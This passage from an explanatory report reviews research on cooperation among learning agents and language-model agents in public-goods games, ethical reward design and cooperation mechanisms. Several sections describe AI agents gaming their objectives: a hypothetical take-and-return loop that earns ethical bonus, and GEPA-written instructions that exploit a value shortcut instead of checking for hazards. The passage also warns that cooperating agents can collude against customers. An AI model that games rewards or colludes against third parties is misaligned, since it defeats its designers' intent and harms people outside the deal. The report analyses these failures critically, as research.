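Reputation allows a more precise response. If the farmers know who failed to pay for the flood bank, they can leave that farmer out of the next project and keep working with the rest. This requires them to see what each person did, which can also do harm. In Ilami and Heydari's simulations of a public goods game, ten copies of a small language model did best when they couldn't see one another's past choices, because seeing them helped free-riding spread. People, too, may stop contributing if they find others taking advantage of them, even when contributing would still benefit them.

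Sanctions change the payoffs directly. In the public goods game, an agent gains 0.5 by keeping a token, so a fine of 0.6 for each token kept makes contributing the better choice. Thomas Hobbes argued for a sovereign on similar grounds, since people who would otherwise fight one another all gain from a power that punishes attacks. Groups can also use rewards. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out that trade unions attract members with private benefits such as cheaper insurance.

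Somebody has to pay to inspect agents and fine them, and enforcement is itself a public good on which others can free-ride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group that relies on penalties is less efficient than one whose members contribute without them. Enforcement may still be worthwhile. If it costs each of ten agents 2 tokens a round, each gets 98 tokens instead of the 100 they would get if everyone contributed voluntarily, but without enforcement they might get only 20. Even if a member is wrong to refuse to pay, the group may not be entitled to force them.

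The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can often manage shared resources, such as fisheries, without either state regulation or private ownership. According to the encyclopedia, she concluded that this works when six conditions hold:

- Members have reliable information about the costs and benefits of different actions.
- They see the resource as important for their own goals.
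- They care about their reputation for returning cooperation.
- They can communicate with one another.
- They can informally monitor and punish one another, and consider it appropriate to do so.
- They have leaders, and trust built up by solving earlier problems together.

Tomas could meet all these conditions without caring about anyone else's harvest, as long as he wants the well to last and his neighbours to keep dealing with him. An altruist like Ines may therefore do more for the total by installing a meter that everyone can read than by using less water herself.

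The conditions are easier to meet in small groups with a strong shared identity. Ostrom thought global agreements could also work, but mainly where national and local efforts supported them. All these arrangements protect people who can respond to a free-rider. Future generations can't fine today's farmers or refuse to trade with them, so farmers who empty the well slowly enough may never have a selfish reason to stop.

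## Designing rewards so that ethical behaviour is each agent's best choice

A fine for emptying the well works even on a farmer who cares about nobody else, because it changes which action is best for that farmer. Designers of learning agents can apply the same idea more precisely, since they write the reward that the agents learn to maximise. If they can set the rewards so that an agent pursuing its own reward behaves as Ines would, the agent doesn't need to work out what would be best for everyone, as she does. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) developed a procedure for this called *ethical embedding* and proved that it succeeds under certain conditions.

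### Two rewards for every agent

The procedure starts from a *multi-objective Markov game*. In a Markov game, several agents act in a shared environment. At each step, every agent chooses an action, their joint action determines how likely each next state of the environment is, and every agent receives a reward. In the multi-objective version, each agent receives a separate reward for each objective. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

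Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use two objectives, an individual reward and an ethical reward. The individual reward might be the size of an agent's own harvest. The ethical reward has a normative part, which penalises wrong actions, and an evaluative part, which gives a bonus for praiseworthy ones. No action can earn both a penalty and a bonus, and all agents get the same ethical reward for the same action.

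An agent's policy is *ethical* if, given what the others do, no other policy would bring it smaller penalties or larger bonuses. The ethical policies with the highest individual reward are *best-ethical*. An agent with a best-ethical policy never gives up any ethical reward for a larger harvest, but if two ways of watering are equally ethical, it picks the one that grows more beans. The agents are in an *ethical equilibrium* when all their policies are ethical, and in a *best-ethical equilibrium* when all are best-ethical.

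### Finding the weight

Most learning programs maximise a single number, so the designer combines the two rewards:

individual reward + w × ethical reward

Here w is the *ethical weight*. Suppose the village has banned pumping at night. Breaking the ban would gain Ines 3 units of harvest and lose her 1 unit of ethical reward. Her net gain would be 3 − w, so obeying is her better choice only if w is above 3. If she lost only half a unit of ethical reward, w would have to be above 6.

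In a game with thousands of states, nobody can read the weight off a table. The procedure finds it in four steps:

1. *Compute the target joint policy.* Fix arbitrary policies for the other agents, find each agent's best-ethical policy against them, and put these policies together.
2. *Find a weight for each agent.* Assume that the others follow the target, and calculate the smallest weight that makes the agent's own part of the target its best choice.
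3. *Take the largest of these weights.* If pumping at night would gain Tomas only 2, a weight just above 2 is enough for him, but Ines needs more than 3, so the designer uses her weight for both.
4. *Let the agents learn.* Each agent learns separately from the combined reward.

The designer looks for the smallest sufficient weight because a very large one could make the agents neglect their individual objectives.

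### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem applies to finite games in which each agent has a policy that is best-ethical whatever the others do. In these games, some weight on the ethical reward makes that policy *dominant*, meaning it earns the agent the highest combined reward whatever the others do. The proof relies on a finite game having finitely many policies without random choices. Any less ethical policy loses some ethical reward, so a large enough weight makes that loss greater than anything the agent could gain.

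An agent with a dominant policy doesn't have to predict what others will do. But the theorem's premise excludes the problem that Whiff and Poof faced. If their ethical reward is the value of the outcome, pushing is right for Whiff only if Poof pushes too, so neither has a policy that is best whatever the other does, and no weight on that reward can create one. The designer could make pushing dominant by rewarding the act itself, but would then have to know already that both should push, so the method leaves the choice of joint action to the designer rather than the agents.

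The procedure for finding the weight tests each agent only against others who already behave well, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also have to assume that any weight that makes the target an equilibrium makes it dominant. This holds in the farmers' Prisoner's Dilemma, where pumping freely gains a farmer 2 if the other holds back and 1 if the other doesn't. If pumping freely lowers the farmer's ethical reward by 1, a weight just above 2 is enough to make holding back the better choice in both cases.

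The condition fails in the version where a lone cooperator ends up with −4. Pumping freely still gains a farmer 2 against a cooperator, but it now gains 5 against a defector. The procedure still returns a weight just above 2. At any weight between 2 and 5, it is an equilibrium for both farmers to hold back, but also for both to pump freely. A weight above 5 would rule out the second equilibrium, as the theorem guarantees, but the procedure would not find it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues intend their method for cases where a few agents can achieve the ethical objective for everyone, as when one passer-by can rescue a drowning child.

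### Apples and a donation box

In a test of the method, two agents gather apples on a grid of 12 cells. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive, and if both reach for the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. Either agent can put apples in a shared donation box or take them out.

An agent's individual reward is +1 for gathering an apple, −1 for donating one, and −1 for every step it spends with fewer than 10 apples. Its ethical reward is +0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room, and −1 for taking an apple when it already has enough. If the ethical reward is multiplied by a weight w, a donation considered alone is worthwhile only when 0.7w is more than 1, so w must be above 1.43. The procedure gave higher weights, probably because an agent that stops to donate also loses gathering time.

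The table shows averages at the end of 50 simulations of 400 steps each.

| Room in the box | Weight | Less efficient agent's apples | More efficient agent's apples | Apples left in the box | Both survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No ethical reward** | – | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% |
| **1 apple** | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% |
| **5 apples** | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% |
| **15 apples** | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% |

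With the ethical reward, the more efficient agent gathered enough for itself and then donated its surplus. The other took apples from the box until it also had enough, and then began to donate. Both agents survived every time.

A larger donation box made the agents' holdings more equal but did not save more lives. When the box had room for one apple, the agents kept 43 between them, as many as without the ethical reward. When it had room for 15, they kept only 27, and almost 15 more lay unused in the box. The agents earned ethical reward for donating whether or not anyone needed the apples.

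### Larger groups and partial views

The exact calculations become impractical in larger environments, and they assume that every agent sees everything. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with deep learning, which uses neural networks to approximate good policies. Its environment was a grid of 512 cells with five agents, only two of them efficient gatherers. Each agent saw only a 9-by-9 area of the grid.

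The researchers first trained the agents with a weight of 10, to get a target policy that clearly put ethics first, and then with a weight of 0. For one of the efficient agents, the first policy earned an individual reward of −164.65 and an ethical reward of 15.33, while the second earned −125.33 and −0.28. The two policies are equally good for that agent when

−164.65 + 15.33w = −125.33 − 0.28w

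which gives a weight of about 2.5. The researchers then trained the agents again with a weight of 2.6. All five agents survived in every simulation, whereas they never all survived with a weight of 0. In 1,000 simulations, no agent took an apple it didn't need.

In this game, the individual rewards mostly reflect how long agents go without enough apples, so their sum roughly measures the shortage across the group. That shortage fell by a third, from 1,715 to 1,142, although no agent's objective was to reduce the total. Both efficient agents did worse than before, and the other three did much better.

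A second paper by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, uses a more systematic search. The search repeatedly halves the range of possible weights and trains agents at each midpoint to see whether they earn about as much ethical reward as the target policy. The researchers applied this to two groups of five agents, each of which needed 40 apples, and then trained new agents with the resulting weights.

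| Efficient agents | Weight | All survive, no ethical reward | All survive, ethical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two of five** | 2.5 | 10% | 100% |
| **Four of five** | 1.72 | 66% | 98% |

The search also confirmed that too large a weight is harmful. Weights of 5 or more lowered the agents' individual rewards and added very little ethical reward.

However, in the group with four efficient agents, the remaining agent's individual reward was −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the target policy. The search accepts a weight if the agents' total ethical reward is close enough to the target policy's, so it doesn't check how the worst-off agent fares.

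The original guarantee does not hold in either paper. Deep learning may settle on policies that do not form an equilibrium, and agents that see only part of a large environment may have no policy that is best whatever the others do. The evidence for the approximate method is therefore experimental, and all of it comes from versions of the apple game. The method also takes a lot of computation, since designing each environment in the second paper required seven training runs.

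### Rewarding the effect on others

The apple gatherers earn ethical reward for actions on the designer's list. A designer could instead reward an agent for how its actions affect others, which is what Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed for a single learning agent. The agent does its own task first, and others then use the environment it leaves behind. When it finishes, its reward includes an estimate of how well the others will do from there. Its objective is roughly

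α₁ × own reward + α₂ × others' expected future reward

The two *caring coefficients*, α₁ and α₂, work like a concern weight, but they don't have to add up to 1.

One of their environments has a factory with a single key. Suppose putting the key back lowers the agent's own reward by 2 and raises the others' expected reward from 4 to 9. If α₁ is 1 and future rewards count in full, the agent puts the key back when 5α₂ is more than 2, which means α₂ is above 0.4.

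Another version gives no credit for leaving the others better off than they were at the start. If their expected reward was originally 6, putting the key back counts as a gain of only 2, and α₂ must be above 1. Such an agent has a reason to avoid harming others but no reason to do them a favour. A third version counts only the expected reward of whoever would be worst off.

When the others' prospects are bad, these rewards can give the agent an incentive never to finish its task, because that puts off the penalty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen with the first version if the agent is able to finish, it loses reward at every step, and future rewards are not discounted.

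The other agents in this model follow fixed policies, so they can't learn to exploit a considerate agent. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) studies groups in which every agent learns. Its RAWL·E agents, the berry harvesters from Woodgate's simulations, follow maximin. Four agents collect berries, eat them or throw them to one another. In the "capabilities" scenario, short agents can pick only the berries on the ground and tall agents only those in trees. In the "allotment" scenario, each agent has its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others.

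After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after. It receives 0.4 if its action raised the minimum, and −0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but didn't. The baseline agents used for comparison have no such reward, but they are not purely selfish, since they also receive 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent.

A baseline agent gets a reward of 1 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing it. A RAWL·E agent gets 0.9 for a throw that helps the worst-off agent, but 0.4 for eating a berry when it could have helped that agent. The immediate rewards therefore favour eating in the baseline and helping in the RAWL·E group.

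The table shows averages over 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps. Well-being is a score based on an agent's health and the berries it carries. The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one agent has everything.

| | Allotment, baseline | Allotment, RAWL·E | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest well-being** | 7.2 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
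| **Total well-being** | 51.5 | 59.8 | 35.3 | 37.1 |
| **Gini index of well-being** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| **Total berries eaten** | 18.9 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 17.0 |

In these simulations, maximin helped the worst-off agents most and also raised total well-being. The differences in berries eaten were not statistically significant, and RAWL·E groups survived only slightly longer. RAWL·E agents also used cooperative norms more often, such as throwing a berry when they were healthy and a neighbour was doing badly.

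The maximin reward may not explain the whole difference. To keep RAWL·E agents from receiving more reward than the other group, the researchers cut the RAWL·E agents' rewards for finding and eating berries from 1 to 0.8. This cut alone makes throwing berries more attractive relative to eating them. A third group with the lower rewards but no maximin reward would have separated the two effects.

The researchers also chose the value 0.4 by hand. Ethical embedding calculates how large the ethical reward has to be, but nothing in RAWL·E ensures that, in a different environment, 0.4 will outweigh what an agent gains by ignoring the worst-off.

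### Who writes the ethical reward?

Ethical embedding takes the ethical reward as given. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that agents will maximise this reward even if a designer specifies it wrongly or maliciously. They recommend that an expert in ethics oversee any real application. This is sensible, but the expert would also need to understand how learning agents exploit rewards.

They state that the size of the bonus for donating doesn't matter in their game, and that a bonus of 2.34 instead of 0.7 would lead to the same ethical equilibria. This seems wrong, because an agent with enough apples could take one from the box, for a penalty of 1, and put it back for a bonus of 2.34. It would gain 1.34 units of ethical reward each time without helping anybody, and a larger ethical weight would increase this gain. With the bonus of 0.7 used in the experiments, an agent would lose 0.3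 each time, so it had no reason to do this.

The claim depends on a theorem that assumes one policy can both minimise penalties and maximise bonuses. In the apple game these aims conflict, because an agent can earn more bonuses by accepting some penalties.

People also disagree about which principle a reward should express. Woodgate warns that building a single moral doctrine into an AI system may impose it on people who reasonably reject it. She and Nirav Ajmeri designed agents, called PriENE, that combine several principles to offset the weaknesses of each. In a berry-harvesting simulation, groups of these agents were fairer and more sustainable than groups that followed a single principle. But they found that different ways of combining principles suit different situations, so somebody still has to choose among them.

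### Agents from outside

Designers of ethical environments expect other people's agents to enter them. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that these third parties may use any learning algorithm and have any priorities. A single combined reward prevents such an agent from ignoring the ethical reward, as it could if it received that reward separately.

An experiment by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues supports this reply. They gave two agents separate ethical and individual rewards, and a learning method that ranks one reward above the other. Both agents survived when they ranked the ethical reward first, but only the more efficient one survived when they ranked the individual reward first.

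The reply assumes that newcomers learn from the designer's reward. If a company has already trained its agent elsewhere, a numerical reward for donating won't change that agent's behaviour. The designer would have to offer or withhold something the company values, such as money or access to the apples. These incentives can be expensive, which Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give as another reason to keep the weight small.

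Where the guarantee holds, a newcomer can't tempt the other agents to misbehave, because ethical behaviour is their best choice whatever anyone else does. But this also makes them easy to exploit. They would keep filling the donation box even if the newcomer kept emptying it, and the less efficient agent might starve. The theorem guarantees only how each agent with the combined reward will behave, so the group may still do badly. None of these experiments included an agent that ignored the ethical reward.

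### Good behaviour and ethical reasoning

If a driver keeps to the speed limit only because of the cameras, we might call the driving safe, but we wouldn't say the driver cares about pedestrians. There is even less reason to say the apple gatherers reason ethically, since they can't tell from their combined reward which part of it is ethical. If the designer removed the ethical part and kept training them, they would presumably learn to keep their apples, as the agents without an ethical reward did.

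Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reply that they want to guarantee behaviour. They follow mechanism design in assuming that designers can change agents' incentives but not their preferences. This is a good reply if the aim is to minimise a shared cost, because a donated apple feeds the agent that needs it whatever the donor's motive.

RAWL·E agents come somewhat closer to reasoning about others. They observe everyone's well-being, so they can respond to any action that affects the worst-off, including actions their designers didn't think of. Woodgate argues that building in a principle also makes the reasons for a decision explicit, because people can justify the decision by citing the arguments for the principle. But those reasons are the designer's, and the agent would follow a bad formula in its ethics module just as readily.

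An agent's understanding matters most when its reward is a poor guide. Someone who donated apples because others were hungry would stop once everyone had enough, but the apple gatherers kept donating until the box was full.

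## How language-model agents behave when individual and group interests diverge

The apple gatherers learned how to behave from the rewards of a single game, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and takes its objective from an instruction in words. A designer who wants an agent like Ines can therefore ask for one. In 2026, researchers published several experiments on what such agents do when their own payoffs conflict with the group's. The agents' behavior depended on the instruction, but also on the size of the group, the rules and what the agents could see.

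### Four agents or sixty-four

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for repeated games. Each model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a short program. The researchers requested a Collective attitude in half the prompts, using the word "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", and a Selfish one in the rest, using "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish". This produced 9,216 programs, which take so little compute to run that the researchers could put 256 of them in one group.

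The programs played three games of 20 rounds, and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round:

- The *public goods* game works like the earlier one with tokens, but each player has a single unit to keep or contribute, and the referee doubles the pool.
- In the *collective risk* game, each player keeps 1 unit or gives it up. Everyone receives 2 if at least half the players give.
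- In the *common pool* game, players harvest a resource that grows back, either with restraint or intensively. If everyone harvests intensively in the first round, nothing is left.

To find out how each model had interpreted its instructions, Willis and colleagues ran every program against all 5,461 possible histories of opponents' cooperation in a four-player, seven-round game. They call the result a *behavioural fingerprint*. The table shows how often the programs cooperated.

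| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude, Collective** | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| **Claude, Selfish** | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| **Gemini, Collective** | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| **Gemini, Selfish** | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| **GPT, Collective** | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| **GPT, Selfish** | 9% | 24% | 15% |

All three models distinguished between the attitudes, but they implemented the collective attitude differently. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective programs were closest to a rule of contributing only if all three opponents had just done so. Claude's and GPT's were closer to contributing if at least one had. Word choice also affected the programs in the common pool game, where the word "collective" led every model to write programs more like its Selfish ones than like those it wrote for the other three Collective words.

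In *self-play*, the researchers mixed one model's Collective and Selfish programs in different proportions. They measured welfare as the group's total payoff, scaled between the lowest and highest possible totals. In the public goods game, the welfare of Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the Collective share fell to around 40%. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every program was Selfish, because many of these programs contributed in the first round. GPT's most typical Selfish program never contributes in the first round and permanently stops contributing after two successive rounds in which fewer than half its opponents contributed, so a group of its copies never starts cooperating.

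The third analysis, *cultural evolution*, simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. After each set of games, a user compared payoffs with another randomly chosen user, and was more likely to copy that user's choices if that user had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying.

| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
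|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| **Collective risk** | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| **Common pool** | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Even the 23% in the collective risk game is a total failure, since a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24%. Such a group scores above zero because the lowest possible total occurs when the contributors fall one short and waste their units.

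Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection explains why small groups did better. If half of all users are Collective, a user's three partners are all Collective one time in eight, and these lucky groups earn enough to attract imitators. With 63 partners, this almost never happens. Playing more games before copying anyone should weaken this effect, because luck averages out, but the Collective shares hardly changed when the researchers raised the number of games from 4 to 16.

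Two features of the games probably matter more. Since the referee always doubles the contributions, a contributed unit returns 0.5 units to its contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so players in the larger group have a stronger incentive to free-ride. A player in a small group also has more influence on the others. A single contributor can keep a conditional cooperator contributing in a group of four, but rarely in a group of 64. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from the effect of group size itself.

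### Rules for selfish agents

Selfish agents can sometimes cooperate under the right rules. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of rules, or *cooperation mechanisms*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, running Gemini both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and told every model to maximise its own points.

The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2. Each player gains by naming a price a dollar below the other's, so two careful reasoners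 both end up at $2.

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In some cases it recognised that one action was better whatever the others did, but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and remember the last three rounds.
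- *Reputation*: players change partners every round and see the new partner's record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- *Mediation*: players can let a mediator choose for them. The mediator's plan is public, and might be to cooperate if everybody delegates and otherwise defect.
- *Contracts*: players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

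In the farmers' Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract might require anyone who pumps freely to pay the other farmer 3. A lone defector would then get 2 instead of 5, and a lone cooperator would get 3 instead of 0. If both defected, the payments would cancel out and leave them with 1 each. Each farmer would therefore do better by cooperating, whatever the other did.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows what happens when users gradually switch to the models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this for reputation.

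| | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.23 | – |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Theory would not predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. If a mechanism involves future rounds, they must be likely enough. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so the players still have to settle on the cooperative one.

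Contracts made cooperation easy because the models wrote and voted on them. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, and the choice that followed needed little thought. When cooperation depended on reputation, each model had to interpret a stranger's history. The models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their explanations, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

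Under these mechanisms, copying high earners drove out defection, whereas in Willis and colleagues' large groups it had driven out cooperation. However, the groups in *CoopEval* had only two or three members, so the contracts still need testing in a group of 64. The simulation also enforced every contract perfectly and for free, and its mediators always kept their promises. Owners of real agents would have to pay for enforcement and find a mediator that everyone trusts.

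### Who sees whose choices

Reputation requires agents to see what others have done, but seeing this led to more free-riding among Ilami and Heydari's ten agents. Their public goods game has the same payoffs as the earlier one with 20 tokens and a fivefold multiplier. Each agent always learned the group's total. The researchers then let agents see one another's past actions, but not their payoffs, through up to 90 one-way links.

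Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, played six games of 20 rounds each. The scores in the table give slightly less weight to later rounds and are not comparable between games.

| | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|
| **Trying an unknown option that might pay more** | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| **Guessing numbers that add up to a hidden target** | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| **Public goods** | 9,299 | 5,514 |
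| **Public goods with a threshold** | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| **Choosing whether to visit a bar that may be crowded** | 192 | 125 |

The payoffs imply that the average contribution in the public goods game fell from about 13 tokens to about 6. Ilami and Heydari think the agents copied the behaviour they saw, and their records support this. In five of the games, agents moved towards the previous choices of others they could see, and in the bar game they moved away from them. Copying helps when agents need to agree or share a discovery, but in the public goods game it mostly spread low contributions.

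The arrangement of the links also affected group welfare. With 40 links, welfare in the last three games was lowest when the network formed two clusters joined by a narrow bridge, 13% to 33% below the best arrangement. This reverses a familiar result from evolutionary game theory, where clusters protect cooperators because cooperators earn more together than defectors on the edge do. That protection depends on agents copying whoever earns most, but these agents couldn't see what anyone earned.

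This pattern comes from three games on each side and only one small model, so it could easily be different elsewhere. If a population started with high contributions, copying might spread high contributions instead. *CoopEval* gives the pattern some support, since stronger models cooperated less when they saw the fuller record. But showing them more past rounds made no difference when they kept the same partner.

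### Hidden help

Malenfant studied help that nobody else can observe directly. Two agents each have a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, it must pay 0.10 and give up the chance to earn 0.35 from its own task. It can then post an anonymous warning. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing the most valuable safe option, and each earns another 0.50 if both choose correctly. If both look up the unsafe option, warn each other and choose correctly, they get 0.55 each. If both do their own task and choose wrongly, they get 0.35 each.

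GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded as a team every time, Claude Opus 4.8 in 78% of cases, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22% and Fable 5 never. Malenfant then used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. Muse's success rate rose to 100%, but the rate at which its agents looked up information for each other fell from 51% to 0.3%.

In this version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, which gave the agents a shortcut. The new instructions told each agent to take the option with the second-highest value. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the link between value and safety, and to zero when he made the lowest-valued option unsafe. Two of the three sets of instructions that GEPA wrote for Opus failed in the same way. The third, which told the agents to look up the information, kept working.

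The game's scoring rewarded the shortcut more than helping. An agent that does its own task and also chooses correctly can earn 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00, almost twice what it gets by helping. GEPA therefore optimized for the objective it was given. A designer who wants agents to check for hazards in case the pattern changes has to include that in the objective.

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, changes both the practice cases and how credit is given. The cases come in sets. Within each set, the cases look identical but have different unsafe options, so no fixed rule can solve them all. CREDIT replays each case with and without the look-up, and credits the look-up only if it improves the result in every case in the set. With the resulting instructions, Muse and Opus looked up the information every time, passed it on and always succeeded, wherever the unsafe option was. The smaller OLMo-7B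 looked it up 99% of the time in the original game but succeeded in only 42% of cases, because it often failed to pass the information on or use it.

CREDIT also led some agents to help when nobody needed it. When the unsafe option had the lowest value, an agent could avoid it by choosing the option with the highest value. Opus still paid for the information every time, though doing so never improved the result.

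### Predicting teamwork from games

If games reveal something stable about a model, its behaviour in them should predict how well it works in a team. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested this with 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model first played six games with ten players in two groups of five. Four teams of two or three copies of the model then analysed a synthetic dataset and wrote a scientific report, all drawing on one shared computing budget. Another language model scored the reports.

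In the weakest-link game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, and nobody gains by doing less than the rest. The models came close to the best outcome in 64% of these games. They came close to it in less than 3% of the common pool and public goods games, where each player gains by taking more or giving less.

The table shows how much report scores changed, in points out of 100, with each one-standard-deviation increase in a behaviour. The estimates control for model size and scores on three ability tests.

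| | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort in the weakest-link game** | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| **Contributions to the group's public good** | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |
| **Contributions to avert a shared risk** | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| **Taking from the common pool** | −6.5 | +65.1 | No clear effect |
| **Taking from the pool when others can punish** | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
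| **Withdrawals in the team production game** | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles predict team performance, but the table doesn't show that cooperative models make better teams. Models that contributed more to the public good wrote less accurate and less complete reports. The two measures of taking from the pool describe nearly the same behaviour, yet their estimated effects on quality are very large and in opposite directions. This often happens when a statistical model includes predictors that rise and fall together. The estimates are probably much less certain than one would expect from thousands of runs, because those runs cover only 41 language models.

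Withdrawals were the only behaviour with a consistently negative effect, and they are hard to interpret. Players in the team production game draw on a shared pool of 200 to improve their own work, and the project succeeds only if both groups' work is good enough. The project succeeds if everyone withdraws 6, but if everyone withdraws 5, it fails and they lose what they spent. A low withdrawal can mean that a model is conserving the shared pool or spending too little on its work for the project to succeed.

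All six games take about a minute and a half to run, compared with ten minutes for one scientific report, so they would be a useful screening test if later studies found a more consistent relationship. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the association they found may not be causal.

### What these games can measure

Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained to reason step by step are more likely to free-ride, but newer evidence is less clear. In their own experiments, Gemini 3 Flash defected with or without reasoning, and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. Because nearly all the models defected, reasoning could hardly have increased defection. Kumar and colleagues' comparison is more informative because their models varied widely in how much they cooperated, and it found no clear difference between reasoning models and others. Together, these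 results give little basis for predicting how much a model will cooperate from whether it reasons.

Prompts affect the results much more directly. A model told to maximise its own points in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is following instructions when it defects, so the low scores in *CoopEval* are not evidence that it would be selfish without that instruction. In Kumar and colleagues' study, even asking models to consider what others were thinking moved them slightly closer to the best outcome for the group.

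Models may also recognise the games. Ilami and Heydari tell each agent in the prompt that it is playing a "public goods game" or a "stag hunt", and Willis and colleagues also name the public goods game in their prompts. The description in one of Gemini's programs cites "Win-Stay, Lose-Shift", a strategy from the academic literature, as its inspiration. A model that has learned the standard analysis may simply repeat it, then behave differently when the same dilemma arises over a shared computing budget. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that familiarity is one reason their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Familiarity seems less likely to explain behaviour in Malenfant's game, which is new, but three models still stopped helping close to the point where it was no longer worthwhile.

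Payoffs in a prompt may not be real interests for a model, since nothing bad happens to it when it loses points. Malenfant checked whether the models understood which action would give them the higher payoff, and Fable 5 and Opus were right every time. But when helping would lower their own payoff, Fable 5 still helped in 98% of cases and Opus in 46%. Their explanations sometimes put the partner's safety first. So researchers can't assume that a model is trying to maximise the payoff in its prompt, even if it can calculate that payoff perfectly.

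This matters less for agents that act for people, because their users really do gain or lose from the payoffs. The games can show what happens when many such agents follow their users' instructions. The results still need repeating on current models, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models than those tested in these studies. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and Willis and colleagues chose small, cheap models.

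### Whether good dispositions are enough

Willis and colleagues gave every agent in some groups a Collective instruction, which comes close to testing whether good dispositions are enough for a group to do well. In the common pool game, all-Collective groups of Claude or GPT agents did well at every size, but all-Collective Gemini groups reached only 50% of the welfare scale with 64 agents.

Collective programs had a different weakness in the collective risk game, where they tended to contribute too much even though only half the players need to contribute. If everyone always contributes, the group gets only about three quarters of the way up the scale. More concern for the group would not help, because the agents, like the farmers with the flood bank, need a way to choose who contributes, and these agents couldn't communicate.

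Agents with a good disposition also have to stay in use. In cultural evolution, users replaced Collective agents with Selfish ones because the Selfish ones earned more, though no agent became more selfish by itself. A developer who wants cooperative agents therefore has to consider which agents users will choose after seeing the results. In a competitive market, users may soon abandon agents whose disposition costs them money.

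In *CoopEval*, even models with selfish instructions cooperated under contracts. But a contract protects only the agents that sign it, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can be collusion against everyone else. If the players in the traveller's dilemma are two shops, cooperating means that both charge $5 instead of $2, and their customers pay the difference. A selfish agent would sign that contract, but one that also cared about the customers would have a reason to refuse.
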